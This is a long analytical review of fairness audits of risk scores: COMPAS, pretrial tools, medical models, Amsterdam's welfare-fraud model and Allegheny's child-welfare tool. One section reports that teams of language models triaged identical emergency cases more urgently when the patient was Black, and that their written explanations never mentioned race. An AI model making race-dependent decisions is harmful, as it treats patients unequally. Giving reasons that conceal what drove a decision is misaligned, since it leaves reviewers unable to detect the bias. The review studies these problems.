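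Many researchers agree with Northpointe on what should count as bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that unequal false positive rates were not a measure of racial bias as she defined it, and that most other researchers didn't use them that way either. Her point concerns the definition of bias and doesn't tell a court how many false positives it should tolerate in either group.

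Northpointe's case is also weaker for low scores than for high ones. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared how long Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS label went without a new arrest. Among people labelled low risk, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often (p < 0.001). The difference remained among people with the same score from 1 to 10, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.033). The paper found no significant difference at medium or high risk. So a low score did not mean quite the same thing for both groups. Correcting this would mean raising some Black defendants' scores, which could widen the FPR gap that ProPublica objected to.

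Reoffending rates among people with the same COMPAS label differed most between men and women, though neither ProPublica nor Northpointe made this central to its case. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sells a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

### Ranking Black and white defendants against each other

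Northpointe's AUCs compared defendants only with others of the same race. Kallus and Zhou also compared Black defendants with white ones, but they scored them with their own logistic regression, trained on ProPublica's data for 6,167 people, rather than with COMPAS. The model estimates each person's chance of *not* reoffending, so a higher score is better for the defendant. Each AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend scores higher than one who did.

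| Person who did not reoffend | Person who reoffended | Chance that the model rates the first as safer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.604 |
| White | Black | 0.813 |

The first two rows give the within-group AUCs. The AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The last two rows give the cross-group AUCs (xAUC). When a Black defendant who did not reoffend is paired with a white defendant who did, the model ranks them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. With the races swapped, the error rate is about 19%. The standard errors of these two figures are about 2 percentage points, and a second model, trained to rank people well, produced almost the same gap.

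Kallus and Zhou also asked who benefits from their model's errors. The model rated white reoffenders as riskier than non-reoffenders of either race 64.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for Black reoffenders. The gap was smaller among non-reoffenders, whom the model rated as less risky than reoffenders of either race 69.8% of the time if they were Black and 78.1% if they were white. They conclude that the errors mainly give risky white defendants the benefit of the doubt.

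Calculations from ProPublica's counts show the same problem in COMPAS itself. For a score with only two levels, flagged and not flagged, each AUC is the average of a true positive rate and a true negative rate. The within-group AUCs are 0.636 for Black defendants and 0.644 for white defendants. Counting ties as half, a Black reoffender outranks a white person with no new arrest 74.3% of the time, but a white reoffender outranks a Black person with no new arrest only 53.7% of the time. This gap of 0.21 is the same size as in Kallus and Zhou's model.

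The gap between the two cross-group AUCs weakens Northpointe's use of equal AUCs as evidence of fairness, at least where a court or probation office ranks everybody on one list. It doesn't prove that a better score was available, since Kallus and Zhou found their model well calibrated in both groups and different base rates alone can produce such a gap. Transforming the scores of Black defendants nearly closed the gap but worsened calibration. It brought the cross-group AUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730.

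### An error in the two-year sample

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data that both sides of the dispute had used. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people only if they had no new arrest. This left 998 reoffenders in the sample who should have been excluded, and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

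Removing them changes the two sides' figures very differently:

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrest among people scored low | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

Correcting ProPublica's sample can't change the false positive rate, because that rate covers only people with no new arrest, and ProPublica selected those correctly. The false negative rate barely changes, because the extra reoffenders ProPublica wrongly included had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

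The error affected Northpointe's figures more. After the correction, about half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest. The gap in PPV grows from 4 points, which could just about be due to chance, to 6 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 10). A flag was therefore somewhat less reliable for white defendants, a modest departure from predictive parity. Barenstein notes that Northpointe had worked from ProPublica's files without spotting the mistake.

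The error matters beyond the original dispute because this may be the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. A model calibrated on the uncorrected file will overestimate the risk of a new arrest by about a quarter on average. The file also contains some wrong matches between scores and criminal records. ProPublica matched them by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400.

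### Arrests in place of offences

Both sides knew whom police had arrested, but not who had committed a crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, this distorts every row of the table.

Suppose a tenth of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest in ProPublica's original sample had reoffended without getting caught, and COMPAS had flagged them as often as it flagged other white reoffenders. The PPV for white defendants would be 68% instead of 59%, above the 63% for Black defendants, and their FPR would be 20% instead of 23%. The near-equality in PPV that Northpointe reported would disappear, and the gap in FPR that ProPublica reported would widen slightly. Nobody knows how many offences went undetected, so these figures only illustrate how much undetected offences could change the results.

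The same doubt applies to the higher arrest rate among Black defendants labelled low risk. COMPAS may have underestimated their risk, or police may have been quicker to arrest them.

Unequal policing can also affect the score itself, because prior arrests and convictions help predict a high score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives an example of two groups, each with 3% of people who go on to commit violence. Those people are identical in both groups, but in the more heavily policed group, risk factors such as a criminal record are more common among people who will never be violent. The same classifier, with ten such risk factors, has a PPV above 50% in the less policed group and 11% in the other. A test of PPV would reveal the problem in this example, but in real data, heavy policing may also inflate recorded offences in the same group, which would raise the measured PPV and hide part of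 the problem.

### Accuracy that simple models match

The COMPAS score that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed isn't very accurate. ProPublica's concordance for all defendants was 63.6% using the three labels and 66.4% using the ten-point scale. Both are below 0.70, the minimum satisfactory AUC under a rule of thumb cited in Northpointe's study. In Barenstein's corrected sample, COMPAS classified 65.8% of people correctly at ProPublica's threshold, compared with 63.8% if it had predicted that nobody would reoffend.

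Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people recruited online with little or no experience of criminal justice. Each of 400 participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. Their guesses were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137 pieces of information.

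*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The finding about untrained participants therefore doesn't extend to risk scores in general. The finding about the two-variable formula is more damaging to COMPAS, because a court could apply such a formula for free and explain it to the defendant. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools and cites a complaint that the company won't disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors.

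*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested the suspicion that COMPAS mostly identifies young people by checking whether the score predicts new arrests better than it predicts things it isn't supposed to measure. The score's AUC was 0.702 for a new arrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black. The paper's statistical test could not establish that COMPAS predicts arrest better than it predicts age or race, although the result for race was borderline.

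The figure for race needs careful interpretation, because any score that predicts an outcome will also predict membership of a group in which the outcome is more common. The calibrated score in the running example works as intended, yet it has an AUC of 0.695 for distinguishing members of group A from members of group B. The figure for age is harder to dismiss, given how well age and prior convictions alone predict recidivism.

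If many models are about as accurate as COMPAS, its gaps between groups are partly a matter of choice. Coston and colleagues found models of similar accuracy with smaller racial gaps. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives.

### Scores and judges' decisions

ProPublica's audit measured the errors of the COMPAS score, not of the court. Its FPR of 44.8% is the share of Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend but were flagged by the score at a threshold ProPublica chose. Judges could ignore the score, so the figure is not the share of these defendants whom the county wrongly jailed. The labels probably had some influence, since Barenstein cites a 2018 study by Bo Cowgill that found a noticeable change in outcomes at the cutoffs between COMPAS labels.

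In *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free and widely used pretrial score based on age, current charge and criminal history. Like other researchers who audit such scores, they could test it only on people whom judges had released, which can make a good score look worse than it is.

A county also can't learn from a validation study whether it is better off with the score than without it. Judges may ignore the score, use it badly or make the same decisions they would have made anyway. Greiner and colleagues recommend randomized trials for some of these questions, and they were running trials in four other places.

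### Validations since 2025

Newer tools rank people about as well as COMPAS or somewhat better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. For tools used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The review also reports that very few validation studies measure calibration, the property on which Northpointe's defence depended.

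PATTERN, the score used in US federal prisons, has had closer scrutiny. A 2018 law requires the government to revalidate it every year, and the National Institute of Justice hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do it. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) report that PATTERN is fairly accurate but not calibrated across racial groups, so people of different races with the same score are rearrested at different rates. They retrained it with a penalty for differences in calibration, and required that a more serious criminal history raise the score and that taking part in rehabilitation lower it.

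| | AUC of PATTERN | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All prisoners | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| White | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Native American | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Improving calibration lowered each group's AUC by at most 0.02, a much smaller loss than in most of the clinical experiments that penalized unequal error rates. Hester and colleagues add that forcing perfect calibration would make the model give everybody the same score. That isn't true of scores in general, since the score in the running example is perfectly calibrated in both groups and still has an AUC of 0.754. The claim may be closer to true for a points-based score that can't use race.

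PATTERN's AUC is 0.05 lower for Black prisoners than for white prisoners, a wider gap than ProPublica found in COMPAS. Among women, however, the AUC is higher for Black prisoners (0.78) than for white prisoners (0.76). Hester and colleagues don't report false positive or false negative rates by race, so nobody could repeat ProPublica's comparison from their figures.

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, set out to validate the PSA across New Mexico. Poor jail records reduced 53,268 potential cases to 10,872, and race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample, so they could not even compare AUCs across racial groups. The share of defendants who appeared in court fell from 90% at the lowest risk level to 48.5% at the highest, but they could not report whether this held for each racial group.

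Older studies of the PSA don't fill the gap. A study of 10,289 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found AUCs of 0.64 for missed court dates and new crimes and 0.57 for violent crimes, with no significant difference by race. A study in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 and some racial differences. Greiner and colleagues studied 6,345 cases in McLean County, where only 8.4% of residents are Black, and their tests by race were inconclusive. Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA while its jails and courts standardize how they record defendants' demographics.

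## Audits of medical risk models

The COMPAS dispute did not settle whether arrests were a good enough stand-in for crimes. Medical scores can have the same problem. One American health score, designed to predict cost, did so about equally well for Black and white patients but missed many of the Black patients who most needed help.

### A score for need that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programs are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered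 everyone else above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements make it unlikely that the difference in chronic conditions arose only because doctors recorded more diagnoses for Black patients.

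The difference arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient, and predicting cost more accurately won't correct this.

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

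| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The larger increase in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, and none of the new models came close to 46.5%. The simulation starts with the original algorithm's top 3% and replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the last patients chosen from each group are equally ill.

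Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the model's target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, without a fairness penalty or separate thresholds. The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and both cost and the number of chronic conditions are only indirect measures of that benefit.

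### Two versions of one measure

The PREVENT equations predict a more suitable outcome, cardiovascular disease itself. Wang and colleagues tested them on the health records of 166,088 Americans, who were followed for an average of 7.1 years. During that time, 2,934 of them developed disease of the arteries, such as a heart attack or stroke. For each group, Wang and colleagues calculated the within-group AUC and their own group-level AUC, which covers every pair with at least one member of the group.

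They also calculated a time-to-event version of both figures, the concordance index. This is the share of pairs in which the person who fell ill first had the higher score. A pair counts only if the other person was still under observation and well when the first fell ill.

| Group | Time-to-event: within group | Time-to-event: group level | AUC: within group | AUC: group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
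| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Publicly insured | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Comparing only within-group AUCs would miss the much lower group-level AUC for Asian patients, which is 0.710 compared with about 0.79 for Black and white patients. In the time-to-event version, however, Asian patients have the highest group-level figure of the three. For publicly insured patients, including other patients in the comparison raises the AUC from 0.676 to 0.825 but lowers the time-to-event figure from 0.683 to 0.630.

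Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If Asian patients fell ill at the average rate, about 280 of them did, which is enough to estimate an AUC to within roughly 0.03. The within-group figures barely differ between the two versions, so the disagreement must come from pairs of patients from different groups.

Cross-group pairs usually have an easy direction and a hard one. In the running example, the easy pairs are those in which the person with the outcome comes from A. A group-level AUC weights the two directions by how many pairs each contributes, and the length of follow-up can change those numbers. Suppose many people in B left the study early, so that four-fifths of the pairs in the easy direction no longer counted. Group A's group-level AUC would fall from 0.779 to 0.719, dropping below A's within-group AUC of 0.754, even though nobody's score had changed.

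It isn't clear that differences in follow-up explain the PREVENT results, and they would have to be large to do so. In any case, the reversal makes the group-level figure a poor basis for deciding whether a model serves a group well. Wang and colleagues take 0.630 to mean that PREVENT ranks publicly insured patients less well once other patients are included, and 0.825 to mean that it ranks them better, although both figures describe the same scores.

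The time-to-event version is probably more trustworthy, because PREVENT predicts risk over ten years and the binary version counts a patient as healthy if their records stop after two. Wang and colleagues also report cross-group values, which would be better still because they keep the two directions apart. They caution that group-level figures are very uncertain for small groups and don't capture calibration.

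*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) compares men and women on PREVENT and reports each direction of the cross-group comparison separately. Concordance was higher among women than among men, but the two cross-group values differed less, and the paper concludes that PREVENT has no substantial cross-group disparity by sex. For race, the within-group comparison showed almost no gap.

### Similar AUCs with poor calibration

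Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, added a calibration test to the usual comparison of AUCs. They studied the three best models from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, using 10,982 skin images that included 261 melanomas. The winning model, ADAE, had an AUC of 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. Its AUC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients. They found no significant difference between men and women within each age band for any model.

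The calibration test trains a second set of models to predict, from facts such as age, sex and lesion site, where the first model's risk estimates are too high or too low. It then checks those predictions on images the second set has not seen. This method doesn't need a list of groups to compare. ADAE failed the test for both overestimation and underestimation. Apart from the risk score itself, age was the most important factor in both failures.

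This is unsurprising because the competition ranked entrants by AUC, which gave them no reason to get the scale of the scores right. Age was no longer a leading factor in the overestimates of one ADAE component that used patients' age and sex. But it was again a leading factor on a second dataset, so giving a model this information may not be enough.

Dominique and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero, so any departure from perfect calibration counts as a failure, and a sample of 10,982 images can reveal small departures. The result therefore shows that some patients' predicted risks were wrong, but not whether the errors were large enough to change anyone's treatment.

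Dominique and colleagues also point to ADAE's false alarms as a sign that it overestimates risk. With its threshold set to catch 95% of melanomas, ADAE wrongly flagged 3,157 images, compared with 2,294 for the third-placed model, although their AUCs were 0.949 and 0.953. The extra false alarms matter to patients, but they aren't evidence of poor calibration, because when the threshold is set to catch a fixed share of melanomas, the number of false alarms depends only on the order of the scores.

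The second dataset, with 603 images and 95 melanomas, recorded patients' skin type on a six-point scale. ADAE's AUC fell to 0.850. The gap between the two lightest skin types was not significant, but the samples were too small to rule one out. Among patients under 65, ADAE's AUC was 0.80 for the lightest type and 0.72 for the next, and even that difference was not significant (p = 0.58). Only 22 images came from patients with the fourth skin type and none from patients with the two darkest, so the study can't show how well these models work on dark skin.

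### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Hospitals could use a model to sort chest X-rays, so that patients whose scans it labels "no finding" wait longer for a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied which patients would wrongly get that label. They trained models on three public datasets and on a combined set of 707,626 images. The average AUCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.859.

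One audit applied the same threshold to everybody and compared the false negative rate (FNR) for disease across groups, which is the share of ill patients the model labelled healthy. In a dataset of 371,858 images from Boston, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

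The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model selectively labelled these patients healthy, because a model that was less accurate for them would have made more errors of both kinds. Their argument rules out random error, but different base rates could produce the same pattern. In the running example, group B has a higher FNR and a lower false positive rate (FPR) than group A, even though the score is calibrated in both.

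Their own data suggest that base rates are at least part of the explanation, since disease was much rarer among patients under 20. When the model reported "no finding", it was wrong less often for younger patients than for older ones, and less often for women than for men. As with COMPAS, the model appears to disadvantage a group by one measure and favour the same group by another.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that groups should have equal miss rates even where disease is less common in some of them. This is persuasive for triage, since an ill 18-year-old at the back of the queue isn't helped by other 18-year-olds being healthy. But they also explain why setting a separate threshold for each group is a poor remedy. It requires the hospital to know each patient's group, can cause large gaps in false alarms, and is unreliable for combinations of groups that contain few patients.

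The recorded diagnoses may also be unreliable, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and nobody had checked its accuracy for different groups. The pattern also differed in the dataset from a research hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health, where the model missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. That hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and its test set contained few people over 80.

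These gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that learns from both images and text. On the Boston data, miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer false alarms.

A later audit found a gap in the opposite direction for one disease. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to recognise an enlarged heart.

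| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate | 43% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 83% |

The AUCs are almost equal, but this model missed the disease less often in Black patients and gave them more false alarms. The table implies that roughly 21% of Black patients' images and 14% of white patients' images showed an enlarged heart, so the group with the higher base rate again had fewer misses and more false alarms. The 2021 finding that X-ray models miss more disease in Black patients may therefore not hold for every disease.

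Bissoto and colleagues also had a computer sort the X-rays into 15 clusters of similar images. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across these clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, race and type of scan. Many clusters reflected the angle of the X-ray or the presence of medical devices, which an audit by race and sex would not have revealed.

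But the clustering used the model's own predictions, which exaggerates the gaps between clusters. In the most extreme cluster, the model flagged nearly every image, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images. Any cluster made up mostly of high scores will show the same pattern. This cluster's AUC of 0.67 is also low partly because its scores vary so little.

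### What preset limits justify

An auditor can set limits in advance to avoid choosing a standard after seeing the results. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, did this for models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital, 18% of which led to a readmission. Adisa would adjust the model if AUCs differed between groups by more than 0.05, or if false negative rates differed by more than 0.10.

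The model that Adisa audited passed for all 16 groups. The largest AUC gap was 0.030, between types of insurance, and the largest FNR gap was 0.034, between racial groups. The test set of 62,285 admissions was large enough to support most of these comparisons. Even for Asian patients, who had only 1,966 admissions, the FNR is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, which makes a 10-point gap unlikely but is not enough to confirm that the gap is within a 5-point limit.

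The result shows that the model made similar errors in every group, but not that it worked well in any of them. It missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each group, and its overall AUC was 0.689. A tool that flagged 61% of patients at random would also pass, with an FNR of 39% and an AUC of 0.5 in every group.

Adisa gives no reason for the limits of 0.05 and 0.10, and their practical effect depends on the number of patients. The test set included 11,213 admissions of Medicaid patients. At the average rate, about 2,000 of these would have led to a readmission, so a 10-point gap in FNR would mean about 200 more missed readmissions in that group. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the follow-up care would have helped those patients.

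Net benefit gives a better reason to use the model. Adisa's threshold was a predicted risk of 22.9%. If that threshold reflects how a hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms, flagging patients does more good than harm whenever more than 22.9% of the flags are right. The positive predictive value (PPV) was at least 27.8% in all 16 groups, so the model was better than flagging nobody in each of them. But the overall net benefit was small, at about 0.029 out of a possible 0.18. The threshold was also the one that best separated the two outcomes statistically, and a hospital that weighed the harms might choose another.

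Adisa did not test calibration by group, and the overall Brier scores are not encouraging. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a readmission as 1 and no readmission as 0, so lower is better. The audited model scored 0.146, while predicting the base rate of 18% for every patient would have scored 0.148. Another of Adisa's models had a slightly higher AUC, 0.696, but its Brier score was 0.217, much worse than the base-rate prediction.

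The limits also can't reveal the kind of problem Obermeyer and colleagues found. Adisa cites their study and describes the racial gaps as much smaller than those in commercial risk tools, but the algorithm they studied also predicted its own target, cost, about equally well for both groups. Readmission, like cost, depends partly on access to care. The records also come from a single hospital, so patients readmitted elsewhere probably count as not readmitted. The recorded error rates could be equal even if this happened more often in one group.

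### The same patient with a different race

All of these audits compare different people, so differences in health, treatment and record-keeping can affect the results. With a language model, an auditor can instead describe the same patient twice and change only the stated race. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) did this for teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care.

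One study used 120 real cases from an emergency department, each written in versions that differed only in the patient's race. Each team consisted of five copies of the same model, which was Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama. The copies first answered independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own in two rounds of debate. A final step combined the five answers into one decision on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

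They tried four ways of connecting the copies. In the first three, each copy could read all the others, only its two neighbours in a ring, or only the previous one in a chain. In the fourth, the copies could communicate through a central member. With five models, this made 20 kinds of team.

Each model's average error was nearly the same for the Black and white versions of the 60 cases checked, differing by at most 0.034 of a level. But equal average errors don't guarantee equal treatment. If a patient should be at level 3, a model that puts the white version at 4 and the Black version at 2 is wrong by one level both times.

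All 20 kinds of team gave the Black version of a case more urgent triage, on average, than the other version. Each kind of team ran three times, and the Black versions got more urgent triage in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. The gap appeared before any debate. Changing the race altered the urgency in 6% to 11% of the independent answers, and when it did, the Black version was usually the more urgent one. For Llama, it was more urgent in 99 cases and less urgent in 11.

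Debate didn't remove the difference, because each team saw only one version of a patient. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a level more urgent than the white version, while the other two rated both the same. After one round of debate, those two joined the majority, so all five copies rated the Black version as more urgent.

The gaps were small, with the largest at 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 up by one level. An audit of real Black and white patients would probably need more than a thousand people in each group to detect a gap of this size, and it could not rule out differences in their health as the cause. Comparing identical cases avoids both problems.

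All 20 kinds of team judged the same 120 cases from one hospital, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across 20 separate experiments would be. Wang, Wang and Yang report no confidence intervals for the gaps. They point out that more urgent triage uses scarce emergency resources and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, even though it might seem to benefit Black patients.

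Several remedies failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing all mentions of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the earlier answers already contained the difference in urgency. In a separate run, the copies wrote out their reasons. None of the 1,983 explanations for the unequal decisions mentioned race, so a reviewer reading them would have seen no sign of the problem. Asking each copy to correct its bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team.

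Wang, Wang and Yang had more success when they gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others, the gap between the copy given a Black patient and the copy given a white patient shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, this worked poorly and widened the gap for three of the five models.

Removing race from the case before any copy reads it is simpler. It guarantees identical decisions, and it barely changed accuracy in their tests. It seems the better choice when a written label is the only clue to race, but real records can contain other clues that deleting the label would not remove.

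## Audits of welfare, lending and hiring tools

The records that welfare offices, banks and employers hold can be clues to a person's background even with race or nationality removed. Amsterdam excluded gender, ethnic background and other legally protected characteristics from a model for identifying doubtful welfare applications, but the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

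### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The city built the model, called Smart Check, to choose which applications its investigators should examine. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, but a flag didn't mean refusal. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and choose cases with less bias than its staff did.

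Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out how journalists audited the model. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The last two rows of this table follow from the rates that Lighthouse published for the original model:

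| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Base rate (application needed investigating) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| FNR | 40.8% | 55.6% |

As with COMPAS, the group with more false alarms also had the more reliable flags. Lighthouse's account doesn't give an AUC, but one can be calculated from the table by treating the flag as a two-level score. The AUC is 0.58 among non-Dutch applicants and 0.59 among Dutch applicants. The model flagged 44.4% of Dutch applicants whose applications needed investigating and 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications didn't, so the AUC for comparing those two groups is 0.50, no better than chance.

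The city chose to equalize the third row, the false positive share. It argued that this spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, whereas the share of flags that are wrong mainly reflects efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to audit, because an auditor only has to check the flagged applications. FPR, FNR and AUC also require knowing which of the unflagged applications were sound. But equal false positive shares can still leave honest applicants in one group more likely to be flagged. With the base rates in the table, a share of 15% in both groups would mean an FPR of 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants.

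In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city retrained it, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to everyone else. This nearly equalized the two groups' false positive shares. However, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else.

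The impossibility proofs rule out closing all of these gaps at once, but they don't show that narrowing one must widen another. A more accurate model can narrow several together, so Lighthouse goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

Before the live pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked cases better than staff did. The model screened every new application from June to August 2023. Neither claim held up well. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original disparity. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one found a problem barely changed. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve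 the pilot.

A difference in base rates probably explains the poor performance. More than half of the applications in the training data needed investigating, whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of people. If the true base rate was near 7% and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 corresponded to a real risk of about 9%, so the threshold was far too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the gaps reversed. Chance may partly explain the reversal. If about 15% of people were wrongly flagged, an audit would need roughly 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have a good chance of detecting a 22% difference.

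The outcome labels were also uncertain, because caseworkers judged whether an application "needed investigating", and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants in the past, the base rates in the table and every error rate would be wrong.

### The Allegheny child welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored calls to its child welfare hotline since 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but staff can dismiss reports of neglect, and the score helps them decide which to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the call. Staff see a score from 1 to 20, and each step covers 5% of the children in the data used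 to develop the tool. Under the rules for recent versions, a score of 18 or more in a family with a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor objects.

The Allegheny tool had an AUC of 0.72 in an internal county report from 2019, cited in *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county. The American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed a slightly later version of the Allegheny tool using Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2014, and reported an AUC of 0.739 in *The Devil is in the Details*.

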